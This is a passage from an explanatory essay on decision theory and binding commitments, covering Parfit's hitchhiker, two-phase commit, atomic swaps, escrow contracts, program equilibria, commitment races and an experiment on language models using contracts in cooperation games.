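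Meacham concludes that if the predictor made its forecast before a CDT agent was born, the agent will still take both boxes and will probably leave with $1,000, even if it can bind itself whenever it likes. Greene thinks such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality, since no theory the agent might adopt could have influenced the forecast. FDT's defenders disagree. The predictor had to work out on Sunday what the program would write on Monday, so it also forecast the program's choice to include the exception. By their reasoning, the program has taken both boxes in a second Newcomb's problem, in which the act is writing code.

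For people, the gap may not matter, because hardly anyone has been predicted in such detail. Software is different, because old copies are easy to keep and run. A program might even benefit from being hard to edit. If the extra work of including the exception cost more than $1,000, CDT would recommend the simpler code that takes one box in both games, and a predictor who foresaw this on Sunday would have filled the box.

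## Which promises cannot be made atomic?

An atomic transaction can secure a promise only if a computer can cancel what one side has provided when the other side breaks its word. A flash lender gets the money back if the borrower doesn't repay, but a driver who has carried a dying hitchhiker out of the desert can't take back the ride. Other promises can't be made atomic because the records belong to separate systems, or because no program can check whether the promises were kept. In these cases, people rely on deposits, courts, reputation, or a forecast of what the other person will do.

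### A ride that nobody can roll back

Parfit's hitchhiker owes the driver $1,000 once they reach the city. If he refuses to pay, a roll-back would have to put him back in the desert and restore the driver's fuel and time. She could threaten to drive him back, but that would be a punishment, and she would have to make a second trip.

A deposit leaves the ride alone and makes refusing expensive. Suppose the hitchhiker hands over something worth D dollars to him, which he gets back only by paying. Let e be the probability that he really does lose it if he refuses. In the city, paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him e × D on average, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends paying if:

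e × D > $1,000

If he is certain to lose the deposit, it must be worth more than $1,000. If the probability of losing it, e, is only 0.8, it must be worth more than $1,250. Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the same advice.

Most people who could deposit that much in the desert could pay the driver there. An exception is someone carrying an object that matters far more to them than to anyone else. A wedding ring might be worth $5,000 to the hitchhiker and $50 to the driver, so it could serve as security but not as payment. He would then have to trust her to return it. He would also have to trust her if he paid in advance, because she could take the cash and drive off.

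A hitchhiker whose only money is in the city has nothing to deposit, so the driver must trust him or forecast what he will do. Her forecast can be much worse than the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) works out the case of a driver who is right 70% of the time:

Policy of paying: 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700

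Policy of refusing: 0.7 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.3 × $0 = −$700,000

Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore recommends paying and, by the same arithmetic, would do so for any accuracy above about 0.50025. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, whatever the accuracy.

### Two banks and a coordinator

Money is easier to return than a ride, but a payment may involve two separate systems. Suppose Alice sends Bob $100 and they use different banks. If both accounts were in one database, it could commit the transfer by writing one record. The banks' two databases can't write their records in a single step, and either could fail before the other finishes.

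The standard solution is called two-phase commit. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021), a tutorial on distributed finance, describes its simplest form, in which one machine acts as coordinator:

1. The coordinator asks both banks to prepare. Each bank saves its provisional change to permanent storage and votes yes, or votes no if it can't.
2. If both vote yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells both banks to make their changes final. If either votes no or fails to answer in time, the coordinator tells both to cancel.

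A bank can cancel its part of a transaction only until it votes yes. Suppose Alice's bank votes yes and the coordinator then breaks down. The coordinator may already have told Bob's bank to commit, so if Alice's bank cancelled, Bob would have $100 that Alice never paid. Or Bob's bank may have voted no, in which case committing would take $100 from Alice and give Bob nothing. So Alice's bank has to keep the $100 frozen until it learns the outcome.

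It can ask Bob's bank, but that may not help. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) points out that if the coordinator fails after every participant has voted yes, the participants may have no way to find out what it decided. They then have to wait for somebody to repair it.

One response, three-phase commit, adds a round of messages. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) explains that the coordinator orders the participants to commit only after they acknowledge a "precommit" message. Other designs appoint a new coordinator when the old one fails. Gray and Lamport complain that they know of no such design with a complete algorithm and a proof that it works. For instance, a classic textbook doesn't explain what a participant should do if two machines claim to be the coordinator.

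"Consensus on Transaction Commit" proposes spreading the decision over several coordinators. With 2F + 1 of them, the system can continue after F have failed, so five coordinators can survive two failures. Ordinary two-phase commit is the case where F is zero. Adding coordinators doesn't remove the wait entirely, because Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic method can guarantee both agreement and progress when even one machine may fail.

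A yes vote binds the bank only because its software follows the protocol. Gray and Lamport assume that a broken machine stops working and never does anything incorrect. Nobody can assume that strangers will follow the protocol when they might profit from breaking it.

### A swap between two blockchains

Suppose Alice has tokens on one blockchain, Bob has tokens on another, and they want to trade. A smart contract can't read or control a different blockchain, so no single transaction can include both transfers. They can instead use an "atomic swap", which relies on a pair of hashed timelock contracts.

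A hash function turns any input into a short code. Computing the code is easy, but working backwards from the code to the input is practically impossible. A hashed timelock contract holds tokens and releases them to the other party if that party supplies the input behind a published code before a deadline. Otherwise the original owner can take them back. With the default deadlines that Han, Lin and Yu (2019), in *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps*, describe, the swap goes as follows:

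1. Alice chooses a secret number and publishes its hash. She locks her tokens in a contract that will pay Bob if he supplies the secret within 48 hours.
2. Bob checks her contract and locks his own tokens under the same hash. His contract will pay Alice if she supplies the secret within 24 hours.
3. Alice gives the secret to Bob's contract and collects his tokens. This makes the secret public.
4. Bob copies the secret, gives it to Alice's contract and collects her tokens.

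If Alice never reveals the secret, both eventually get their own tokens back. Bob's contract expires first to protect him. If both contracts expired together, Alice could collect his tokens at the last moment and leave him no time to collect hers.

However, *Open problems in cross-chain protocols* (2021) notes that an atomic swap is atomic only within a window of time. If Bob falls asleep after step 3 and misses the second deadline, Alice can reclaim her tokens and keep his as well. The paper also describes how Alice can lose money before the window opens. If she locks her tokens and Bob never responds, she pays one network fee to lock them and another to get them back.

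### The free option

In his last step, Bob only collects tokens he is already entitled to. Alice makes the last real decision at step 3, and she can take up to a day over it while prices move.

Suppose each side's tokens are worth $10,000 when Bob locks his. Alice's tokens keep their price, while Bob's are equally likely to rise or fall by 5% before she decides. If they rise, she completes the swap and gains $500. If they fall, she lets the deadline pass and loses nothing. She gains $250 on average, at Bob's expense.

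In finance, the right to buy something at a fixed price until a deadline is an American call option, and the buyer pays the seller a fee for it, called a premium. Han and colleagues show that an atomic swap is equivalent to such an option with a premium of zero. One remedy is for Alice to add a deposit, which goes to Bob if she abandons the swap and returns to her if she completes it:

| Bob's tokens after a day | Alice must complete | Alice may abandon freely | Abandoning costs $250 | Abandoning costs $500 |
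|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,500 | +$500 | +$500 | +$500 | +$500 |
| $9,500 | −$500 | $0 | −$250 | −$500 |
| Alice's average | $0 | +$250 | +$125 | $0 |

The last column follows the hitchhiker's rule. Under CDT, Alice keeps her promise only if breaking it costs at least as much as keeping it. A $250 deposit compensates Bob for some of his loss, but she still abandons the swap when the price falls. A deposit slightly above $500 would make her complete it, although a larger price fall could still lead her to abandon it. Alternatively, she could pay Bob $250 at the start, which he keeps whether or not she completes the swap. She would then have bought the option at a fair price and could abandon the swap without cheating anyone.

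A 5% move in a day isn't extreme for cryptocurrencies. Han and colleagues found that, in the year to May 2019, the largest daily moves in eight currency pairs ranged from 8% to 25%. They estimated a fair premium for a 24-hour option on such pairs at about 1% to 2.3% of the asset's value, though their abstract gives 2% to 3%. For shares and ordinary currencies, the premium was about 0.3%.

Bob has an option too, since he can watch the market after Alice locks her tokens and then decide whether to lock his. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (2020), earlier work had neglected this. If Bob doesn't lock his tokens, Alice can't use hers until her 48 hours are over. Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, call leaving a swap midway a "sore loser" attack and propose that both parties pay deposits.

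Suppose they agree that Bob should get $200 if Alice leaves, and Alice should get $100 if Bob leaves. Bob deposits $100 on Alice's blockchain, but Alice has to deposit $300 on Bob's. The contract holding Bob's deposit can't read the other blockchain, so it can't determine who was at fault. It pays Alice $100 whenever Bob fails to collect her tokens, even if he failed because she didn't reveal the secret. The extra $100 in her deposit offsets this, so Bob still nets $200.

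One party has to deposit first, and the other might leave immediately afterwards. Xue and Herlihy conclude that this risk seems impossible to remove but that traders can make it as small as they like. Traders can start with a deposit of one coin, use it to protect a deposit of 100, and use that to protect a much larger sum.

Some traders avoid the problem by buying options openly. In the slides *Trains, Hotels, and Async*, Tribble (2019) considers a traveller who wants both a train ticket and a hotel room, or neither, from sellers that use separate systems. Locking both systems would give whoever confirms last "an uncompensated option". Tribble suggests that the traveller first obtain a short-lived right to buy from each seller. Once the traveller holds both rights, they can choose in one place whether to use both or neither. If the hotel is full, the traveller loses at most the price of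 the right to buy the train ticket.

### A weaker guarantee for honest parties

Larger deals have more points at which someone can back out. *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) gives the example of a ticket broker named Alice. Bob will sell two theatre tickets for 100 coins, and Carol will pay 101 for them. Alice wants to pass the tickets to Carol and 100 of Carol's coins to Bob, keeping one coin for herself. The tickets and the coins are on different blockchains, and Alice owns neither at the start.

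An all-or-nothing guarantee would require every transfer to happen or none. Herlihy and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce this among people who may do anything they like. A participant might neglect to collect what they are owed, or even pay to disrupt the deal. They therefore replace it with conditions that protect only "compliant" parties, meaning those who follow the agreed steps:

- Every compliant party ends with a result it finds acceptable. Completing the whole deal is acceptable, and so is no transfer at all, or anything better than either.
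- No asset that belongs to a compliant party stays locked up forever.
- If everyone complies and still wants the deal, all the transfers happen.

Under these conditions, Alice can't end up with tickets she paid for and can't sell. But the sleepy Bob in the atomic swap, who loses his tokens and gets nothing in return, isn't protected, because he didn't follow the steps.

According to Herlihy and colleagues, the third condition also requires messages to arrive within a known time. Van Glabbeek, Gramoli and Tholoniat (2019) prove in *Cross-Chain Payment Protocols with Success Guarantees* that without a known maximum delay, no method can guarantee to finish a payment across blockchains by a fixed time, even if the participants do nothing worse than crash. To cope with unpredictable delays, Herlihy and colleagues have all parties consult one shared ledger, which restores something like the single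 record a database writes when it commits.

"No worse off" also overstates how well an honest trader is protected. Someone whose tokens are returned after two days counts as unharmed, even if the price fell by 10% while they couldn't sell. Xue and Herlihy designed their deposits to compensate traders for this. *Failure is (literally) an Option* describes a change in what failure means. In two-phase commit, failure is a breakdown that engineers try to repair, but in a swap it can be a sensible choice that the person making it should pay for.

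### Parcels that no contract can observe

A blockchain can record who owns a token, but it can't record whether a parcel arrived or a driver took someone to the city unless a person reports it. Online shops usually solve this with escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Several smart contracts try to do the same without the third party.

Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, analyses the usual design. Suppose Alice wants to buy a lamp from Bob for $100. She deposits $200 and he deposits $100. After the delivery date, each tells the contract whether the lamp arrived. If both say yes, Bob gets $200 and Alice $100. If both say no, each gets their deposit back. If they disagree, the contract destroys all the money. Leaving aside the value of the lamp, their gains and losses are:

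| | Bob reports "delivered" | Bob reports "not delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports "delivered" | Alice −$100, Bob +$100 | Alice −$200, Bob −$100 |
| Alice reports "not delivered" | Alice −$200, Bob −$100 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

On a blockchain, one report comes before the other, and whoever reports first can gain by lying. Bob can keep the lamp and immediately report that he delivered it. Alice can then tell the truth and lose $200, or confirm his lie and lose $100. If she cares only about her own money, she confirms it. Alice can cheat in the same way by receiving the lamp and being first to report that it never came. Supporters of the design argue that neither party gains by lying if each expects the other to tell the truth, but this assumes that they report simultaneously.

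Hiding the reports until both are in doesn't help, because Bob wants Alice to know what he has reported. If the contract punishes him for revealing it, he can prove it indirectly. He puts $1,000 into a second contract, which returns the money only if his hidden report was "delivered". Alice can read that contract and infer his report.

Goharshady extends this attack to every two-party escrow contract that meets six basic requirements, such as ending by a fixed date and making the buyer worse off if the reports disagree. The result holds if both parties are rational and the blockchain can run any program. Buyers therefore have to use a third party, accept the risk of extortion, or be willing to lose money to punish a cheat.

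Goharshady calls the last of these irrational, as it is for a buyer who follows CDT. An FDT buyer might refuse to confirm the lie if the seller decides whether to cheat based on a reliable forecast of her response. She has no such reason to refuse if the seller cheats every buyer without forecasting their responses.

The same difficulty would arise if the hitchhiker and the driver used this kind of contract. The hitchhiker would need $2,000 in the desert, and the driver could leave him there and report that she had delivered him safely.

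### Is an ordinary loan a Newcomb problem?

Lenders make most loans without a roll-back or a deposit that covers the whole debt. A 2026 blog post, *Newcomb's Paradox occurs in real life*, argues that this makes lending a real Newcomb problem. Lenders can sue defaulters or damage their credit scores, but their main protection, according to the post, is to lend only to people they predict will repay.

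In the post's example, a borrower receives $1,000 now and owes $1,200 at the end of the year. The corresponding Newcomb game has an entry fee of $1,200, due next year. The first box always contains $1,200, also payable next year. The second contains $1,000 today if the predictor forecast that the player would take only that box. Taking only the second box corresponds to repaying the loan, and taking both corresponds to defaulting.

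The game matches a real loan in three of its four outcomes:

| | Favourable forecast, in both | Unfavourable forecast, in the game | Unfavourable forecast, in real lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, or repay | +$1,000 now, −$1,200 next year | −$1,200 next year | Nothing |
| Both boxes, or default | +$1,000 now | Nothing | Nothing |

An honest player pays $1,200 for an empty box if the predictor misjudges them. When a lender misjudges an honest applicant, it refuses the loan, so the applicant owes nothing and never gets to choose whether to repay.

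Only people with a loan decide whether to repay one, so they already know that the forecast was favourable, whereas Neal requires the forecast to be hidden from the player. An ordinary loan is therefore much closer to Parfit's hitchhiker, or to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If defaulting has no consequences, EDT recommends it, just as CDT does. The post presents loans as a challenge to two-boxers, but they equally challenge anyone who takes one box on evidential grounds.

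Under FDT, a borrower considers which policy would have been best before the lender's decision. Suppose that owing $1,200 next year is as bad for the borrower as paying $900 today, and that the lender's accuracy is R for both honest and dishonest applicants. If the forecast depends on the borrower's decision procedure, then:

Policy of repaying: R × ($1,000 − $900) = R × $100

Policy of defaulting: (1 − R) × $1,000

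Repaying is the better policy only if R exceeds about 0.91. This borrower therefore needs a very good predictor, although the post says a moderately good one is enough. The threshold is far above the usual 0.5005 because the borrower gains only $100 from a loan they repay and could gain $1,000 from one they don't.

A loan business can thrive even if lenders don't forecast this well. Ignoring the value of a year's wait, the lender makes $200 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default, so it breaks even if five in six borrowers repay. If 95% of all applicants would repay anyway, it could approve everyone and make an average of $140 per loan.

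Many lenders also predict whether a borrower will repay by grouping borrowers into categories, using records such as income and past payments. On the usual reading, FDT then gives the borrower no special reason to repay.

### Courts, reputation and character

People repay loans for several reasons, and most of them work under CDT.

Courts make default expensive after it happens. Suppose a defaulter has a 70% chance of having to pay the $1,200 plus $600 in costs. Default then costs $1,260 on average, so CDT recommends repaying. Unlike a deposit, courts can also draw on wages the borrower hasn't yet earned by ordering payment from them, so a person with nothing to hand over today can still make a credible promise. But this works poorly if the borrower will never have much to take, or if nobody can find them.

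Newcomb's problem leaves out reputation, which few borrowers can ignore. A default can hurt a borrower's reputation and so affect the next forecast, though not the one already made. If a default would make borrowing $150 a year more expensive for ten years, it would cost the borrower $1,500, and CDT again recommends repaying. With only three years of borrowing ahead, the cost would be $450, which is too little for CDT to recommend repaying. On a blockchain, a default may cost nothing in future borrowing, because people can use a new key for every transaction, as Goharshady notes.

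Character can secure repayment even where no court or future lender is involved. Someone who would rather lose $1,200 than break a promise, or who cares what happens to the lender, will repay under CDT because they prefer to. A lender who recognises such people can lend to them safely. The forecast helps the lender choose borrowers, but it doesn't give those borrowers their reason to repay.

In the hitchhiker's story, no court can enforce the promise, and the driver and hitchhiker are usually assumed never to meet again. The decision theories disagree only when the hitchhiker also doesn't care about keeping his word and the driver has still foreseen his choice.

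Lenders could in principle look for borrowers like that. Suppose one lender approves applicants by lottery and another by closely modelling how each applicant decides. Neither can sue or report a default, and the borrowers feel no obligation to either and know how each lender chose them. Borrowers who follow CDT or EDT would repay neither lender. Those who follow FDT would repay only the second, and only if its forecasts were accurate enough.

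## What happens when several agents can bind their future actions?

Agents that can bind their future actions can cooperate where unbound agents wouldn't, even if each cares only about its own payoff. But an agent that commits before the others can often take most of the gains, so each has a reason to commit first. A lone agent might bind itself because someone is predicting what it will do. When there are several agents, each can also make its commitment depend on what the others commit to.

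### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Suppose a player's payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $5 | $1 |

Defecting pays more in both columns, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends it. Two players who follow CDT get $1 each when they could have had $3.

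Now suppose each player can first sign a contract that requires them to cooperate if the other player has signed the same contract and to defect if not. This is a conditional commitment, a binding rule that makes one's action depend on what others do or commit to.

| | Other signs | Other doesn't sign and defects | Other doesn't sign and cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | $3 | $1 | $5 |
| Don't sign, and defect | $1 | $1 | $5 |
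| Don't sign, and cooperate | $0 | $0 | $3 |

Signing never pays less than the alternatives, and it pays $2 more than defecting if the other player signs. A CDT agent should therefore sign if it sees any chance that the other player will. Evidential and functional decision theory (EDT and FDT) also recommend signing, unless some odd correlation makes signing evidence that the other player won't sign.

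As in an atomic transaction, neither player has to trust or predict the other. If both sign, both cooperate, and no signer cooperates alone. The contract can still give both players a reason to sign if it sometimes fails to detect a missing signature. If the other player has signed, and their contract detects a missing signature with probability e and otherwise makes them cooperate by mistake, then refusing to sign and defecting is worth e × $1 + (1 − e) × $5 on average. This is less than the $3 from mutual cooperation if e exceeds 0.5.

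The contract has to read the other player's signature and carry out the chosen action, so it can't cover acts that no program can check. If each player is certain the other won't sign, neither gains by signing alone, so both may keep defecting.

### Two identical agents without a contract

Suppose instead that there is no contract, but the players are two copies of the same program and know it. They run on separate machines and can't communicate.

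Under CDT, each copy assumes it can't influence the other's choice. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth $3 × p and defecting is worth $1 + $4 × p. Defecting is better by at least $1 whatever p is, so both copies defect and get $1 each.

Each copy faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the other copy's choice takes the place of the prediction. Under EDT, each copy's choice is evidence about the other's. If the two choices match with probability r, the expected value of cooperating is $3 × r and that of defecting is $5 − $4 × r. Cooperating is better when r exceeds 5/7 (about 0.71), and r is close to 1 for exact copies. Under FDT, the copies share a decision procedure, so each gets $3 if the procedure outputs "cooperate" and $1 if it outputs "defect". Both theories therefore recommend cooperating.

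The contract and the shared procedure both give each player $3, but for different reasons. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* notes that programs that can read each other can punish a mismatch, but that nothing ensures they would still have matched if one player had chosen differently. The argument for cooperating with a copy requires that assurance. The contract works without it because a player who deviates gets a different response.

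### What can a commitment depend on?

If Alice's commitment depends on Bob's and Bob's depends on Alice's, it isn't obvious that either commitment will produce an action. Game theorists have avoided this circularity in several ways, which differ in what a commitment can depend on.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of an action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) defines such a game for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program takes the other's source code as its input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". If the players submit prog₁ and prog₂, player i receives:

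uᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁))

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares its text with the other program's, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. Because it only compares text, it avoids the circularity of two programs that each have to run the other. Two copies earn $3 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most $1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

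Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what they could guarantee alone, which here is $1. The payoffs needn't be fair. In one equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other defects half the time, so the first averages $1.50 and the second averages $4.

Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, they defect against each other. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright, and every program in the chain copies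 that. With ε = 0.05, a chain contains 20 runs on average. A player who always defects against this program earns only 0.05 × $5 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.20 on average.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then repeating the other player's last move. The program doesn't extend easily to larger groups. With three players, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls the result a "hydra of simulations".

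Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. No other program can exploit it. If the maximum length is large enough, it cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "a proof of this statement would make it true", it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that the copies cooperate, and a proof of it would make it true because the copies would find the proof and cooperate.

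Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, replace programs with abstract commitment devices, each of which responds to the device the other player chooses. For any two-player game, they construct a single set of devices that can produce every achievable payoff above the guaranteed minimum. Either player can still choose to play the original game without a device. Their working paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, gives legal contracts as an everyday example, because each party's commitment to honour the contract depends on the other's. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. If every shop makes that promise, undercutting wins no customers, so the shops can cooperate at their customers' expense by all charging what a monopolist would.

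*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) lets a commitment depend only on the other player's action, not on their program or device. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. A simple contract could collect a rule and a deposit from each player, find actions consistent with all the rules, and carry them out.

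If both players choose to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges a pair of rules by the consistent outcome they like best. A player who switches to "always defect" leaves mutual defection as the only consistent outcome and gets $1 instead of $3. No other pair of rules supports cooperation, and matching is safe because the other player cannot push a matching player below $1. But the result depends on the optimistic assumption. If the contract picked mutual defection whenever it was consistent, both players would get $1.

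Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that with four or more players, some set of rules supports every possible outcome, including terrible ones. They therefore look for rules that are safe and easy to justify. For a shared project, they suggest that each player match the average contribution of the others, rounded down. If one player commits to contributing nothing, everyone's contribution falls to zero, so that player gains nothing by free-riding.

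### The first to commit

In these models, players choose their commitments simultaneously. But people deploy smart contracts one after another, and anyone can read the contracts already on the blockchain.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, represent a game as a tree of possible moves and a contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's branches. They prove that if only one player can deploy a contract, that player is in effect a Stackelberg leader, who commits to a plan before the other player responds. Heinrich von Stackelberg described this position in 1934 with the example of a dominant firm and its rival. If both players can deploy contracts, the one who goes first has an even stronger position, because that player's contract can specify a response to every contract the other might deploy.

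Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100. Alice offers Bob a whole number of dollars, at least $1, and he accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. Both follow CDT.

| Who can commit | What they commit to | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | $99 | $1 |
| Only Bob | Reject any offer below $99 | $1 | $99 |
| Alice, then Bob | Alice: offer $1, whatever Bob commits to | $99 | $1 |
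| Bob, then Alice | Bob: reject any offer below $99, whatever Alice commits to | $1 | $99 |

Alice makes the offer in every row, but when either player can commit, the first to commit takes $99. In a swap between blockchains, a player instead gains by keeping the right to decide later.

The first agent to commit can also exploit the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if contracts can randomise. Alice could sign a contract to cooperate with probability 0.34 if Bob commits to cooperating, and to defect otherwise. Bob then expects 0.34 × $3 = $1.02 from committing and $1 from refusing. Under CDT he should commit, which gives Alice an average of $4.32.

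A follower might do better if it is known to refuse such terms. As with blackmail, FDT can recommend that Bob reject $1, but only if Alice bases her demand on a forecast of his response.

### Which games do commitments change?

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if letting the players commit, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. For example, a game is resilient if its ordinary equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome. A game that is not resilient has one player with a coin and another who can trigger nuclear annihilation. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin, since the second would not carry out a threat to trigger annihilation. If the second player can deploy a contract that triggers it automatically unless the coin is handed over, the first player hands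 it over.

A game that is resilient when several players can commit is also resilient when fewer can. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that the reverse doesn't hold. If only Alice can commit, Bob will defect whatever she commits to, so committing doesn't help. If Bob can commit after her, she can promise to cooperate only if he commits to cooperating, and both get $3.

Testing a game for resilience is efficient if the game has two players who can see every earlier move. In general, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and no fast method is known. Landis and Schwartzbach also compare two escrow contracts with the same purpose and find that only one is resilient. In the other, a seller can deploy a further contract that forces the buyer to deny receiving goods that did arrive, and the buyer loses the deposit.

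*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) finds a similar weakness in the auctions that allocate space on a blockchain, where users usually bid fees to get their transactions into the next block. One user can deploy a contract that secures a place for almost nothing and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space. The attack works if the highest bidders don't value a place much more than those in the middle. Users benefit overall at the expense of the miners who collect the fees.

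A contract can also turn competing sellers into a monopoly. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) models this with vendors selling popsicles along a one-way boardwalk. The vendors represent miners who fill successive blocks, and walking further represents waiting longer for a transaction. Suppose a buyer values a popsicle at $1 from the first vendor and $0.90 from the second. Without contracts, the second vendor cuts its price to zero, so the first can charge at most $0.10 and the buyer keeps a benefit of $0.90.

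If the first vendor can commit before everyone else, it can deploy a contract that gives its popsicles away if any other vendor commits to charging less than $1. A vendor who undercuts then sells nothing, because the buyer can get a free popsicle sooner. If all the others commit to charging $1, the first vendor collects $1 and the buyer gains nothing. Without the contract, nobody would believe the threat, because carrying it out would cost the first vendor its profit.

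The other vendors earn nothing whether they obey or not, so they have no incentive to obey. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest sharing a small part of the profit with them or raffling it among them. The researchers don't think anyone could carry out the attack today, partly because most blockchains support only a limited set of instructions.

### Commitment races

If the first agent to commit gets nearly everything, each agent wants to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger of this race for agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent ignores how its options arose, so it will give in to a commitment already made if resisting would leave it worse off. Knowing this, others want to commit before it does.

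Suppose Alice and Bob each name a share of the $100, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than $100. Each can immediately commit to demanding $99 or wait to see what the other does. If both wait, they split the money evenly. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Bob commits | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice commits | $0 | $99 |
| Alice waits | $1 | $50 |

If Alice thinks Bob will commit with probability q, committing is worth $99 × (1 − q) and waiting is worth $1 × q + $50 × (1 − q). Committing is better if q is below 0.98. If each commits with probability 0.98, neither can gain by changing. But then both commit about 96% of the time, which wastes the whole $100, and each averages only $1.98.

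If Bob knows that Alice will look at what he has done and then accept whatever remains, he has a strong reason to commit first. Alice might have done better by visibly refusing to look, even though looking before she commits might seem wiser. The race therefore rewards agents for committing before they have learned or thought enough to know whether the commitment is sensible.

Good forecasts make the problem worse, because a commitment can work before anyone has made it. If Alice predicts that Bob will demand $99 whatever she does, and gives in, Bob gains from a commitment he hasn't yet made. An FDT agent may refuse to give in because doing so is what makes the commitment work. But if two agents each adopt a stubborn policy, expecting the other to predict it and yield, both will again get nothing.

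### Can agents avoid the race?

One proposal is for an agent to commit before predicting what the other agent will do, since it can't give in to a threat it hasn't foreseen. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on this idea (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the weaker claim that the proposal might still prevent a disaster if the two sides' commitments conflict only slightly.

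Agents who disagree slightly about what is fair can still reach a deal most of the time if they refuse larger demands with higher probability. Suppose Bob thinks an even split of $100 is fair and commits to accepting a demand for x dollars, where x is more than 50, with probability 49/x. Alice then gets $49 on average from any demand above $50, so she does better by asking for $50. If she sincerely thinks her fair share is $55 and demands it, Bob still accepts 89% of the time. If both had committed to refusing anything less than their own idea of a fair share, they would never have agreed.

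However, Bob's policy can deter Alice only if she knows it before she commits. If she has already bound herself to demanding $99, he still turns down the remaining $1 about half the time. The agents may therefore race to announce their policies instead.

Another proposal is to make commitments provisional. Each agent would announce a commitment and, after a fixed delay, confirm or withdraw it depending on what the others had announced. This follows the logic of an atomic transaction. If Alice and Bob both announce demands for $99, neither demand has taken effect, so they can withdraw both and try again. But each would still want to be the one who refuses to withdraw, which could start a race over the final decision.

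A coordinating contract could also collect sealed commitments and open them together, so that nobody goes first. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's system could work this way. But it couldn't stop Alice from binding herself elsewhere beforehand, for instance by deploying a second contract that takes a large sum from her unless she submits a demand for $99. All of these remedies depend on controlling when commitments become binding, which the agreed system can't do for commitments made outside it.

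### Language models that can sign contracts

Recent experiments have tested whether AI agents based on language models use binding agreements when they can. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues had six models play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and instructed each to maximise its own points. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They played under several arrangements:

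- **Contracts.** Players agreed on payments that depended on their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, for instance, a rule that anyone who defects pays the other player $3 would make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player did.
- **Mediation.** Players could let a third party choose for them according to a published rule. With the rule "cooperate if everyone has delegated, and defect if not", this is essentially the contract described at the start of the section.
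- **Repetition.** The same players met again and remembered recent rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners each round but could see their partners' records.

The models designed the contracts and mediators themselves, then voted on which to use. On a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates, their average payoffs were:

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
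|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23% to 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

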